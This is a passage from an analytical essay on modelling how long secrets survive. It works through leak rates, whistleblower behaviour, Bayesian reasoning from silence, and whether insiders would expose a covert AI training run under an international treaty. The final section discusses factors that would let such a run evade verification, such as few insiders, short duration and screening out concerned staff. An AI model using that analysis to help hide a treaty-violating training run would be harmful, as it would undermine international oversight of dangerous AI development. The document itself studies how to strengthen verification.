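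But if Hagen's few hundred replaces 411,000, p has to change too. With 300 insiders and the published rate, a Moon landing hoax that needed constant upkeep would take about 2,400 years to reach a 95% chance of exposure. If 300 people also knew of PRISM, the matching rate gives about 24 years, compared with 1.8 years for the whole staff under the standard formula. Even if nobody replaced the 300 as they died, the chance of a leak in their lifetimes would be about 98%. So Hagen's headcount weakens the argument against a hoax much less than it appears to. The 98% is very uncertain, though, because it rests on a single exposure and a guess about how many people knew of PRISM. At the lower end of the 95% interval for PRISM's hazard, it would be 13%.

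The leaks counted must also come from the people included in N. Dentith argues that none of Grimes's three cases was exposed by a conspirator. Whitehurst found problems by checking other people's work, Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job, and Dentith regards Snowden too as an outsider who discovered what was going on. If N included only conspirators, these cases would contain no leaks, and p could not be estimated from them. Hagen partly defends Grimes, since the leakers worked inside the institutions and so belong in a count of insiders. He thinks the most relevant number is how many people were in a position to find out, but that it may be too vague to measure.

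For a past program, the best available substitute is usually a list of people who had clearance. This list leaves out people like Whitehurst, but the error largely cancels if the modeller uses the same kind of list for the new program.

### Differences between people

Even if the modeller counts the insiders correctly, they may not act independently. For a given number of insiders, differences in how talkative they are matter little, because the group's hazard depends only on their average leak rate. But the modeller usually knows only how common talkative people are, and a particular group may have more or fewer of them by chance.

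Suppose each of a program's 1,000 recruits has a 1% chance of being a talker. Talkers have a leak rate of 1 in 100 per year and everyone else never leaks, so the average rate is 1 in 10,000. Over half a year, L is 4.87%, compared with 4.88% if everyone had the average rate. Over 50 years, the secret has a 1.9% chance of surviving, compared with 0.7% if everyone had the average rate. A group of 1,000 nearly always contains close to the expected ten talkers, so variation in their number makes almost no difference over a short time. It matters more over decades, because the few groups with hardly any talkers account for a large share of the secrets that last.

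### Differences between programs

Loyalty, fear and moral outrage can affect everybody in a program at once, and these shared influences matter much more. All the insiders have a reason to talk if the secret is a massacre, and a reason to stay silent if the penalty for talking is death. Hagen makes a similar point about training. He cites Fletcher Prouty, the military's liaison with the CIA in the early 1960s, who described some insiders as professional secret-keepers. Hagen argues that their record provides little evidence about how political operatives behave, and vice versa.

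Beri (2026) found in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* that at least 87% of the whistleblowers had apparently moral reasons for reporting. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act were each present in 40–80% of cases. These figures come only from people who spoke, so we cannot tell from them how much each factor changes the leak rate. But most of these factors depend at least partly on the secret and the organisation, so colleagues would often share them.

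Surveys of people who witnessed wrongdoing also give different results in different workplaces. *The role of personality in whistleblowing* (Fischer et al., 2024) cites one survey in which 26% of witnesses at a military base reported what they saw, and another in which 39% did in the Australian public sector. These shares aren't comparable to a leak rate of a few per million per year, because the surveys asked about ordinary problems such as mismanagement and discrimination, and reporting a problem is not the same as revealing a state secret.

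To see the effect of such differences, take a set of programs with an average cumulative hazard of 5, meaning that each would on average be expected to leak five times. If all the programs are alike, the chance that a secret survives is e^(−5), or 0.7%. Now suppose that the cumulative hazard, H, varies between programs and follows an exponential distribution, in which low values are common and a few are very high. The average chance of survival is then

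∫₀^∞ e^(−H) × (1/5) × e^(−H/5) dH = 1/(1 + 5) = 17%.

The average hazard hasn't changed, but secrets are 25 times as likely to survive, because a secret can come out only once. A program with an H of 10 is almost certain to be exposed, so raising its H to 20 barely changes its chances. Lowering another program's H from 10 to zero makes its secret completely safe. The higher hazard in some programs therefore doesn't cancel out the lower hazard in others. In an extreme case, if half the programs have an H of 10 and half have an H of zero, the average is still 5, but half the secrets survive.

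With the exponential distribution, only 18% of programs have an H below 1, but they account for 70% of the secrets that survive. The difference grows from small to huge as the average hazard rises, as the next table shows.

| Average cumulative hazard | Survival if programs are alike | Survival if hazards vary exponentially |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 67% |
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
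| 5 | 0.7% | 17% |
| 20 | 2 in a billion | 4.8% |

This affects inspectors much more than plotters. With an average leak rate of 1 in 10,000 and a secret that has to last two years, a plotter who accepts a 5% risk of exposure can include 263 people instead of 256. An inspector who wants to be 95% sure of a leak needs an average H of 19 instead of 3, or about 95,000 people instead of 15,000. The exponential distribution is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how much programs vary. But a very high exposure probability calculated from an average leak rate is likely to be too high.

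### When one person's choice affects another's

People inside the same program also respond to each other. One disclosure may encourage a second, as when a colleague sees that the first leaker survived. If any single leak exposes the secret, later leaks don't change L, but counting them as independent inflates the estimate of p. Suppose a researcher counts leaks and expects 0.3 per program, but each original leak prompts two more on average. There are then only 0.1 original leaks per program, and L is 9.5% rather than 26%. Complaints and resignations inside the program, by contrast, can encourage a leak while the secret still holds, which raises the hazard rate.

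Colleagues can also make a leak less likely. Economists and sociologists study this with the volunteer's dilemma, which Andreas Diekmann described in 1985. Suppose every insider would like the secret to come out, but whoever reveals it pays a cost. Each would rather leave it to somebody else. An insider who speaks pays the cost for certain, while one who waits loses the benefit only if all the others stay silent too. If q is the chance that each person speaks, the two choices are equally attractive when

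(1 − q)^(N − 1) = cost/benefit.

If the cost is half the benefit, a sole insider always speaks. The chance that at least one insider speaks is 75% with two insiders, 54% with ten, and 50% with 1,000. Each person's chance of speaking falls a little faster than 1/N, so adding people makes a leak slightly less likely, which is the opposite of what the standard formula predicts.

Experiments give the idea some support. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019) had one player propose how to divide a pot of money. Only some of the other players, the insiders, knew the pot's size, and they could tell the rest. Insiders could gain by revealing that the pot was small, because outsiders might otherwise reject an offer that looked unfair. Only concern for the outsiders could explain revealing a large one. Close to 60% of insiders blew the whistle when the outcome depended on them alone. An earlier version of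 the study, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility*, reports that insiders did not leave disclosure to others when they expected to gain money from it, but were otherwise much less likely to disclose when another potential whistleblower was present.

If two insiders each had a 60% chance of speaking and acted independently, the chance of at least one disclosure would be 84%. For that chance to stay at 60%, as with one insider, each person's chance would have to fall to 37%. Whether people are less likely to speak when others also know may also depend on the strength of the evidence. In *Reporting Fraud*, managers with strong evidence were more likely to report a fraud if they alone knew of it, because they felt more personally responsible. With weak evidence, it made no difference whether others knew.

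These experiments suggest that p can fall as N grows, in which case a rate fitted to a small program would be too high for a large one. However, none of them involved thousands of people, prison sentences or years of silence.

### Modelling the decision to speak

The agent-based models that Grimes called for exist in neighbouring fields. *An agent-based approach to modeling insider threat* (Sokolowski, Banks and Dover, 2016) simulated every employee of an organisation over ten years. Emotion, reasoning and colleagues influence each employee, and the model counts how many become disgruntled enough to be a threat. *Modelling the impact of organization structure and whistle blowers on intra-organizational corruption* (Nekovee and Pinto, 2019) simulated how corruption spreads between employees and found that it takes hold more easily in flatter organisations. Neither model predicts when a particular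 secret will come out. In computer security, *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020) reported finding no formal model of whistleblowing and proposed a game that includes a whistleblower and a reporter, to show how information passes between them.

The most developed model of the decision itself concerns Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Ercole (2026), in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*, argues that 30 years of reforms have failed because they overlook the whistleblower's colleagues. The model has three players: one potential whistleblower, the managers of a hospital trust, and a large group of colleagues. In each period, events run as follows:

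1. Something goes wrong, with a severity that varies at random.
2. The whistleblower sees it and decides whether to report it.
3. If there is a report, each colleague forms a slightly inaccurate impression of the severity and decides whether to support it, stay silent or build a case against the whistleblower.
4. The managers see how many colleagues support the report, and accept or dismiss it.

The whistleblower gains B if the managers accept the report, receives a punishment P if they dismiss it, and suffers a personal loss C either way. Reporting is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above (P + C)/(B + P). If B is 10, P is 5 and C is 1, the chance has to be above 40%. A law that cut P to 1 would lower the threshold to 18%.

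The managers accept a report only if the share of colleagues who support it reaches some level s. A colleague therefore has to guess what the others will do. Ercole solves this with a method called global games, in which small differences in what people see lead to a single predictable outcome. A colleague who is exactly undecided treats every level of support from zero to 100% as equally likely, and so gives the report a 1 − s chance of success. Setting aside the option of building a case against the whistleblower, colleagues support the report if the severity they perceive is above

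(c + g + D × s/(1 − s))/b.

Here c is the effort and trouble of supporting the report, and g is the disadvantage of drawing attention to one's own conduct. D is the advantage of having stayed silent if the managers dismiss the report, and b is the credit, per unit of severity, for having supported a report they accept.

Suppose b and c are 1, g and D are 2, and s is 50%, all invented values. The threshold is then 5. If the true severity is 4, nearly all the colleagues stay silent, even though they privately believe the report. If it is 6, nearly all support it. Removing g lowers the threshold to 3, so the colleagues who were silent at a severity of 4 now speak. If the managers instead require 80% support, the threshold rises from 5 to 11.

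The whistleblower's punishment, P, does not appear in this threshold. Legal protection can therefore lead to more reports without leading to more successful ones. Ercole's main remedy is an amnesty for colleagues who give evidence, modelled on leniency programs for cartels. The same reasoning would apply to a secret program in which everyone has broken the law, since confirming a leak would mean admitting to a crime.

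A history of dismissed reports also makes later ones less likely to succeed, which a constant leak rate cannot represent. New managers can see from the files that earlier reports were "unsubstantiated", but not whether anyone investigated them. Suppose 80% of reports are genuine in a hospital with a good reporting culture and 40% in one with a bad culture, and managers believe half of all reports receive a proper investigation. Each dismissal then multiplies the managers' odds that the culture is good by (1 − 0.5 × 0.8)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.75. After ten dismissals, those odds have fallen by about 94%.

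In Ercole's model, the number of colleagues also doesn't affect the chance of success, as long as the group is large. The colleagues all see nearly the same thing and act together, so the result in each period depends on whether the severity is above the threshold. A modeller could turn this into a hazard by estimating how often the severity exceeds that threshold. That would require measuring fears, rewards and loyalties inside a secret group, which is harder than counting its members.

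## From leak to exposure, and what silence shows

In Ercole's model of hospitals, a true report can fail because colleagues do not back it up. Grimes left out this possibility by assuming that one leak is always enough to expose a secret, and Grimes's COVID-19 paper does the same. But a leak leads to exposure only if the relevant audience accepts it, and acceptance can take years. Hagen points out that in all three programs used to estimate the leak rate, insiders had given warnings to no effect.

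### Warnings that failed

Mark Klein, a technician at the phone company AT&T, learned in 2002 that the NSA was installing a secret room at the company's San Francisco office. From October 2003 he worked there on circuits that carried internet data, according to EFF. He came forward only after the New York Times reported on domestic spying in late 2005, when he had already retired. He arrived at EFF's office on 20 January 2006, according to its lawyer Cohn in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'*. Newspapers covered his story and Congress took an interest, but in Hagen's judgment little came of it.

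William Binney spent three decades at the NSA and quit after finding that the agency was using his software to spy on Americans, according to KPBS's *Before Snowden* (2014). In 2002 he and two colleagues asked the Pentagon to investigate the agency, but Type Investigations (2013) reports that they complained about money wasted on a failed project called Trailblazer. In 2007 a dozen armed FBI agents burst into his home, and he says in Illinois Public Media's *Before Snowden* that they came "to keep us quiet".

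Thomas Drake, who also worked at the NSA, alerted Congress, and he turned to a newspaper reporter only after official channels had failed. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. The case collapsed before trial, but by then it had ruined him professionally and financially, according to The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016).

Edward Snowden knew what had happened to Drake, so he skipped the official channels and gave his documents directly to journalists. In the Government Accountability Project's *Veteran NSA Whistleblowers*, Binney also thought the earlier cases had influenced Snowden's decision. If so, these leaks were not independent of one another, because Snowden learned from the earlier failures what to do differently.

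Hagen thinks Snowden succeeded because he had proof. But Klein had documents too, as EFF emphasizes, so proof does not guarantee success.

It is also debatable whether these were failed leaks of PRISM, since the program reportedly began in September 2007, after Klein had come forward and Binney had complained. Their warnings count as failed leaks only if the secret was the NSA's mass surveillance in general. A modeller who defines it that way should also date the secret from 2001, when President Bush authorized warrantless surveillance. The secret would then have lasted almost 12 years instead of six, which roughly halves the fitted leak rate.

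The Tuskegee warnings clearly concerned the same secret. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the study before he succeeded in 1972, and Dentith writes that Buxtun went to the press because managers did not take his worries seriously. Hagen also cites the historian Susan Reverby on a group of Black professionals that included Bill Jenkins, a Public Health Service employee. They wrote an editorial denouncing the study and sent it to the New York Times and the Washington Post, with no result. Grimes acknowledged that others had raised ethical questions in the mid-1960s, but he used 1972 as the end date because Buxtun's disclosure was the one that drew attention.

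At the FBI laboratory, Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors, who ignored them. He then went to the Justice Department, lost his job and, by Hagen's account, waited ten years for vindication. The letters stayed inside the bureau, so they are better seen as complaints that preceded a leak than as failed leaks.

Hagen replies to Dentith that the people who exposed the three programs were at least insiders at the institutions concerned, but not every exposure comes from an insider. Hagen gives the counterexample of COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert campaign against political groups, which no insider revealed. Klein is harder to classify, because he worked on the secret but was never on the NSA's staff.

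Other disclosures never led to exposure. Hagen mentions E. Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer who confessed on his deathbed to a marginal role in a plot to kill President Kennedy, and Lloyd Jowers, who said he had helped to arrange the murder of Martin Luther King. A civil jury accepted Jowers's story, but the government did not. Hagen argues that a confession rarely settles the matter, since outsiders cannot easily tell a real one from a false one, and he does not claim that either of these was true. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, describes a conspirator who drunkenly confesses to a stranger in a bar. The stranger would probably not believe the confession without documents, recordings or other witnesses.

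### Adding belief and delay to the model

Two more quantities can represent these failures. Let q be the share of leaks that the audience eventually believes, and D the delay between a leak and exposure. If each leak has the same chance q of succeeding, independently of the others, successful leaks are also a Poisson process, with a rate of pqN instead of pN. A successful leak exposes the secret by time t only if it happens before t − D. Once t is greater than D, the exposure probability is therefore

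L = 1 − e^(−pqN(t − D)).

Before that, L is zero.

In the earlier example of 1,000 people with a leak rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, L after two years is 18% if every leak exposes the secret at once. If the audience instead believes one leak in three (q = 1/3) and takes a year to do so (D = 1), the exponent falls from 0.2 to 0.0001 × 1/3 × 1,000 × 1 = 0.033, and L falls to 3.3%. These values of q and D are invented. The table shows the separate effects of q and D, and how they change if the secret has to last for 20 years.

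| Assumption | L after 2 years | L after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every leak succeeds at once | 18% | 86% |
| One leak in three succeeds, at once | 6.4% | 49% |
| Every leak succeeds, after one year | 9.5% | 85% |
| One leak in three succeeds, after one year | 3.3% | 47% |

Delay matters a lot for a short secret but hardly at all for a long one. Disbelief reduces the expected number of successful leaks by the same proportion no matter how long the secret lasts.

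A fixed delay is too rigid for very short secrets, because it makes exposure impossible until D has passed. In reality some leaks succeed within days and others take years. If F(s) is the share of successful leaks that the audience accepts within s years, the formula becomes

L = 1 − e^(−pqN × A), where A = ∫₀ᵗ F(s) ds.

If the delay in the example averages one year but follows an exponential distribution, then F(s) = 1 − e^(−s). After two years L is 3.7%, close to the 3.3% for a fixed one-year delay. After six months L is 0.35%, whereas with the fixed delay it would be zero.

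With a q of one third, an average of two leaks would fail before one succeeded, so the extended model predicts earlier warnings like Klein's. Estimating q by counting these failed warnings would make it look higher than it is, because researchers look for them mainly after a later one has succeeded. Warnings about secrets that never came out are therefore mostly missing from the record.

The modeller also has to decide whether q applies to each attempt or to each person. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success, someone like Buxtun who makes five independent attempts has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are probably not independent, since an editor who has turned down a story once may turn it down again.

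The value of q probably also varies from secret to secret. Hagen suggests that it depends on how easily opponents can discredit the leaker, how good the evidence is, whether the plotters can offer a fairly innocent explanation, and how badly powerful people want to stop the story.

### What a fitted leak rate already includes

An estimate of p based on past exposures already includes q, so multiplying it by q would count q twice. Grimes, for example, fitted his rates to the dates on which secrets came out, so he estimated pq, the rate at which insiders leak successfully. If the audience believes only one leak in three, the true leak rate is three times his figure, but the chance of exposure stays the same.

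With the standard formula, for example, the rate fitted to PRISM is 3.85 in a million. At that rate, a similar program with 30,000 staff has a 21% chance of exposure within two years. Multiplying the rate by a q of one third would reduce this to 7%, but it would count disbelief twice. The fitted rate needs adjusting only if the new audience is more or less likely to believe a leak than the old one was. The correct factor is then the new q divided by the old q.

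Delay is partly included in the same way. Suppose PRISM's six years were five years before a successful leak and one more year before anybody accepted it. Fitting a constant hazard to all six years gives 0.116 per year, while allowing for the delay gives 0.139 per year after the first year. L is 50% after six years either way, but after two years it is 21% without the delay and 13% with it. Using 0.116 and also subtracting a year would give 11%, which is too low because part of the delay is counted twice.

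In the Tuskegee case, the estimated leak rate depends on which date counts as the first leak. If the first leak was the questions raised in the mid-1960s, it came about 18 years after Grimes's start date of 1947, and the public took another seven years to notice. The fitted leak rate would then be 5.7 in a million instead of 4.1.

### A study of thirty whistleblowers

The best recent evidence on how people go from knowing a secret to disclosing it comes from Beri's study of 30 whistleblowing cases, published in March 2026. He drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, most commonly intelligence. For each case, he filled in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic sources. Many of the results are ranges because some facts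 were missing.

The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man in his mid-forties at an organisation with more than 10,000 employees. At least 90% worked for the organisation they reported, and about four in five of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, but only 20–33% had taken part in it. These figures support both Hagen's expectation that leakers come from inside the institution and Dentith's expectation that they are not conspirators.

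Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside. By their last report, at least 83% had gone outside. Whitehurst and Drake also reported internally before going outside. A modeller could count the internal stage as part of D or as time before the leak, but not both.

At least two thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, which is some evidence against a constant leak rate. The wrongdoing typically lasted about three years in the 19 continuing cases with a known end date. If a person who knew from the start had the same small chance of speaking in each of three years, only about a third of those who spoke would do so in the first. The comparison is rough, because many people must have discovered the wrongdoing late and had less time to wait. Still, the early reporting fits Ross's argument that someone who has kept a secret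 for years can be expected to go on keeping it. Klein, who waited more than three years, is an exception.

Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Beri thinks this number is low partly because of the sample, since anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous.

The study cannot provide a leak rate or q, because its cases include only people who spoke, succeeded and became well known. Calculating a leak rate requires the number of people who knew and the number of years they kept quiet. Beri acknowledges that the sample leaves out failed reports and wrongdoing that nobody reported. He tried to compensate by recording whistleblowers' unsuccessful early attempts and what he could find out about colleagues who stayed silent, but he judged the data on colleagues too sparse to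 publish.

### "Someone would have talked"

Many people dismiss conspiracy theories by arguing that someone would have talked by now. Keeley (1999), in *Of Conspiracy Theories*, applied this argument to the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Some people believe that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms covered up its failure to prevent the attack. Keeley found it implausible that none of the agency's staff in the city would have revealed this, "if not to the press, then to a lover or family member".

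Hagen replies that this is personal incredulity presented as fact. He also questions whether nobody talked. If an agent told his wife, the story might have stopped there, or become a rumor that strangers had no reason to believe. The public can observe only the absence of exposure, which is weaker evidence than the absence of leaks.

Bayes's rule shows how much this evidence is worth. Take the odds that the secret exists, meaning the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't. If it exists, the chance that it has not come out is 1 − L. If it doesn't exist, there is nothing to expose, so the chance of silence is 1 (setting aside false accusations that people come to accept). The rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these two chances:

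odds after silence = odds before × (1 − L).

Suppose somebody thinks a plot is as likely as not to exist, and L is 95%. Silence lowers the odds from 1 to 0.05, so the probability falls from 50% to 4.8%. If the initial probability had been one in a million, silence would lower it to about one in 20 million.

Ross overlooks the starting odds when he discusses the climate conspiracy theory. He takes Grimes's 95% chance of exposure to mean that the theory has about a 5% chance of being true. But 5% is the chance of silence if the plot exists. Hagen quotes Coady's remark that nobody familiar with American history could doubt that the government regularly runs clandestine operations. This is relevant to the starting odds but gives no indication of L.

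The next table applies the rule to secrets that have held for 50 years, using the standard formula and Grimes's lowest rate of 4.09 in a million. The last column is for someone who initially gave the plot a 10% chance of being real.

| Insiders (N) | L after 50 years | Silence multiplies the odds by | A 10% probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6% | 0.94 | 9.5% |
| 3,000 | 46% | 0.54 | 5.7% |
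| 22,000 | 98.9% | 0.011 | 0.12% |
| 411,000 | almost 100% | 3 × 10⁻³⁷ | practically zero |

On these figures, silence is overwhelming evidence against a Moon landing hoax known to all 411,000 people at NASA, but almost no evidence against one known to only 300. A 50-year silence would divide the odds of a hoax by 20 if about 14,600 people knew about it.

Applying a leak rate based on the NSA's whole staff to a plot known to 300 people mixes two ways of counting, because the rate counts all employees and the plot counts only those who know the secret. If only 300 people knew of PRISM, the rate per person who knew is about 100 times higher. At that rate, fifty years of silence would multiply the odds that the plot exists by about 0.002, or by about 0.02 if nobody replaced the 300 as they died. Silence about a small plot could therefore be strong evidence against it or almost none, and a modeller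 can't tell which without knowing how many people shared the earlier secret.

The figure for 411,000 people is far too extreme, because it assumes that the model is exactly right. If there is even a 1% chance that the group had some way of keeping the secret forever, the chance of silence is at least 1%. If hazards follow an exponential distribution across programs, with the same average, the chance of silence is 1/(1 + 84), or 1.2%. If each person's leak rate starts at Grimes's figure and halves every year, it is 9%. Under these last two assumptions, silence lowers a 10% probability of a hoax to about 0.1% and 1% respectively. Silence is still strong evidence against a hoax on this scale, but strong enough contrary evidence could outweigh it.

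Ross is right that evidence other than the silence has to count. He compares the problem to a lottery. A win is extremely unlikely beforehand, but a player who sees the winning numbers on television can still be sure of having won. In Bayes's rule, each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds, provided that it is independent of the rest. A document 1,000 times as likely to exist if the plot is real than if it is not would outweigh a silence that divides the odds by 20. Believers usually think they have such evidence, so an argument from silence alone seldom persuades them.

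### Large plots, small plots and new plots

Silence also changes which version of a theory is most credible. Suppose somebody gives a 5% chance to a Moon landing hoax with 411,000 insiders and another 5% to one with 300. At Grimes's leak rate, 50 years of silence rules out the first but barely lowers the probability of the second, so the total falls from 10% to about 5%. Almost all of that remaining 5% belongs to the smaller plot, so the total would be about the same however quickly the larger one would have been exposed.

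Keeley gives a reason to doubt that plots stay small. When investigators find nothing, believers have to suppose that the investigators are in on it too, and then the journalists who trusted them. He objects that this requires distrusting so many people and institutions that it undermines the grounds for believing anything. In the formula, each added accomplice raises N, which makes the same silence stronger evidence against the plot.

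Ross answers that plotters can deceive investigators instead of recruiting them. In his example, a few CIA officers arrange Kennedy's murder, and Allen Dulles, a former director of the agency, steers the official inquiry away from them. That adds one person to the plot. Ross accepts that some theories would still require many plotters. Hiding a flat Earth, for example, would require astronomers, space agencies and rival governments around the world.

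New theories are harder to test by silence, because insiders have had little time to talk. Ross notes that Keeley's general argument doesn't help with them, whereas a model that includes time, t, does. Even with 411,000 insiders and no delay, L after one month is only 13% at Grimes's rate, so a month's silence would reduce a 10% probability that the theory is true to 8.8%.

When somebody claims to have been part of a plot, the claim may not be much stronger evidence than silence, because famous crimes attract false confessions. Suppose a confession would eventually surface in 60% of cases with a plot and 50% of cases without one. A confession would then multiply the odds of a plot by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and the lack of one would multiply them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

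Silence is even weaker evidence if the press holds back what it learns. Dentith discusses the philosopher Lee Basham's idea of "toxic truths", which editors suppress because they fear what publication would do to society. This would make q lowest for the most damaging secrets. But an editor who suppresses a story they know is true becomes one more person able to leak it, so suppression raises N as it lowers q. Dentith adds that the public can ignore a secret even without a cover-up. Many people in the 1970s knew that the police planted evidence, but tolerated it because they trusted the police to choose the right suspects.

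## Whether the rates carry over to a covert training run lasting months

A covert training run may end before its insiders have had much time to talk, so an inspector checking an AI treaty is in much the same position as someone judging a new conspiracy theory. The table applies the standard formula to a run that must stay secret for six months, using the lowest and highest leak rates that Grimes fitted to real programs.

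| Insiders (N) | L at the lowest rate (4.09 per million) | L at the highest rate (245 per million) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 5,000 | 1.0% | 46% |

The headcounts are assumptions, not estimates of how many people a covert run would need. The middle one is in line with the National Academies' guess of several hundred or more for a clandestine nuclear weapons program.

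With 500 insiders, the median time to exposure is 5.7 years at the highest rate and 339 years at the lowest, so a six-month run would usually finish unnoticed. At the highest rate, about 5,700 people would have to know about the run for it to have an even chance of exposure within six months.

For 200 insiders to have an even chance of exposing a six-month run, the leak rate would have to be ln 2/(200 × 0.5), or about 0.7% per person per year. This is 28 times Grimes's highest rate and about 1,700 times his lowest. It is more plausible than those multiples suggest, because he calculated his rates from whole staffs, while the 200 people here all know the secret. If only the 28 hair examiners at the FBI laboratory counted as insiders, the rate for that case would be 0.44% per year. At that rate, 200 people would have a 36% chance of exposing the run, compared with 2.4% at the published rate.

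### Why years do not scale down to months

The table also assumes a constant hazard. This matters more for a run lasting months than for a secret lasting years, because each of Grimes's rates is an average over at least six years and doesn't show when the risk was greatest. If most of the risk came late, the first six months were much safer than the average suggests.

Statisticians often describe a changing hazard with the Weibull distribution, in which the cumulative hazard grows as a power of time. If m is the median time to exposure, then

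L = 1 − e^(−ln 2 × (t/m)^k).

When t equals m, L is one half whatever the value of k. The number k, called the shape, determines when the risk comes. The hazard at time t is the slope of the cumulative hazard:

h(t) = (k × ln 2/m) × (t/m)^(k − 1).

If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the standard one. If k is 2, the hazard rises in proportion to time. If k is 0.5, the hazard falls over time, quickly at first and then more slowly.

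If PRISM had an even chance of exposure by the end of its six years, as Grimes assumed, its median time to exposure was six years. Six months is one twelfth of that, so (t/m)^k is 1/12 with a constant hazard, 1/144 with a rising one and 0.289 with a falling one. Multiplying by ln 2 gives cumulative hazards of 0.058, 0.0048 and 0.20. The table shows the resulting chances of exposure and those for longer periods.

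| Time since the start | Rising hazard (k = 2) | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.5% | 5.6% | 18% |
| 2 years | 7% | 21% | 33% |
| 6 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 years | 94% | 75% | 62% |

The three curves agree about PRISM at six years, but their predictions for the first six months differ by a factor of 38. Grimes's data don't favor any of them, because the shape of a curve can't be estimated from a single date of exposure. The height of the curve is uncertain too. Even with a constant hazard, the 95% interval from PRISM's one exposure puts the probability of exposure in the first six months anywhere from 0.2% to 26%.

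One reason to expect a rising hazard is that a project usually begins with a few people and recruits more as it goes on. If the number of insiders grows steadily from zero to 500 over six months, the group accumulates 125 person-years, instead of the 250 it would accumulate with all 500 there from the start. The total grows with the square of time, which gives the k = 2 curve. At Grimes's highest leak rate, L is then 3.0% instead of 5.9%.

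Leaks also take time to prepare and publish. Edward Snowden first wrote to the journalist Glenn Greenwald in December 2012, and the first articles based on his documents appeared in June 2013. A six-month training run that began the day he first wrote would have ended a few days before those articles appeared. Grimes's rates include such delays but spread them over many years, which makes early exposure look more likely than it was.

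Other evidence points towards a falling hazard. Beri found that at least two thirds of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. If people mostly decide soon after they learn a secret, much of the risk comes when they join and little of it depends on how long the project lasts. A modeller can represent this by giving each person a one-off chance, a, of exposing the secret on learning it, in addition to the yearly leak rate:

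L = 1 − (1 − a)^N × e^(−pNt).

Suppose a is 1 in 1,000, an invented value. With 500 insiders, the one-off risk alone gives a 39% chance of exposure, whether the project lasts six months or ten years. Adding Grimes's highest yearly rate for six months raises this only to 43%. Keeping a covert run short would then add little safety. The number of people the organizers had to approach would matter most, including anyone who refused to join but had heard enough to report the project.

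*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes, among other enforcement methods, that investigators pose as recruiters for a covert project to catch researchers willing to join or chip owners willing to rent out their chips. This would make real recruiting riskier, because a researcher who received a real offer would have to consider that it might be a trap, and reporting it would be the safe choice. The method should work better against a private group than against a government, which would not run such operations against its own project, so a foreign intelligence service would have to run them.

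The modeller also has to choose what period to count. Before training begins, somebody has to obtain the chips, prepare a site and hire staff. If 200 people know of the plan for a year beforehand and 500 know during the six-month run, the total is 450 person-years, and L at the highest rate is 10.4%. Insiders can still leak the secret after the run ends. That would be too late to stop the training, but it could still lead other states to respond before anybody makes much use of the model. For a treaty meant to prevent the training itself, the modeller should count only the time before the run is complete.

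### What might make insiders more willing to talk

Insiders in a covert training run might have stronger reasons to speak than those in PRISM. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that some people involved in a secret violation may worry about the danger from superintelligent AI. That worry would fit Beri's finding that most whistleblowers had moral motives. It would also give insiders a personal reason to stop the project, since they and their families would share the danger.

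How much this raises the leak rate depends on whom the state recruits. Suppose that 50 of 500 insiders fear the technology, each of them has a 1% chance of speaking during the six months, and the others never speak. The expected number of leaks is 0.5 and L is 39%. If the state replaces 45 of the 50 worried people with others who never speak, the expected number falls to 0.05 and L to 4.9%. These values are invented, but they show why an opinion survey of AI researchers in general would be a poor guide to the leak rate. A state would choose people who thought the project was safe, or who believed that the other side was cheating too.

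Lawmakers have begun to protect people who report dangers at AI companies. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, forbids large AI developers from punishing employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. It covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes most of a company's workforce. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The European Union's AI Office opened an anonymous channel in November 2025 for reporting breaches of the EU's AI law.

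These measures mainly address companies that break domestic rules. An engineer in a government's covert project cannot expect protection from that government, which may treat the report as espionage or treason. An offer of asylum abroad would matter more to such an engineer than a domestic statute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes asylum in its design for a whistleblower program. It rates such programs as highly feasible and estimates that states could have them ready in less than a year. The rating covers how easily states could set up a program, not how many insiders would use it.

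An insider also needs a way to report. Baker and colleagues warn that the state under inspection might block or alter messages, or punish the senders. They suggest that every employee visit a building the inspecting side has physically secured, all for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had something to report. This would protect staff at known AI companies and data centers. A state would be very unlikely to send staff from a site it denies having, so the visits would help only if some insiders also worked at a declared site or had colleagues there who noticed something.

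Money is another possible motive. Baker and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which reported awarding $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. It pays them 10–30% of the fines their tips contributed to. A treaty body would probably have no fines to share, so its members would have to fund the rewards. Beri notes that, according to economic research, the best design depends on what motivates whistleblowers, but the papers on design contain little about those motives. If most people speak out for moral reasons, larger rewards may lead to few additional leaks. They could still help someone who wants to speak out but cannot afford to lose a career.

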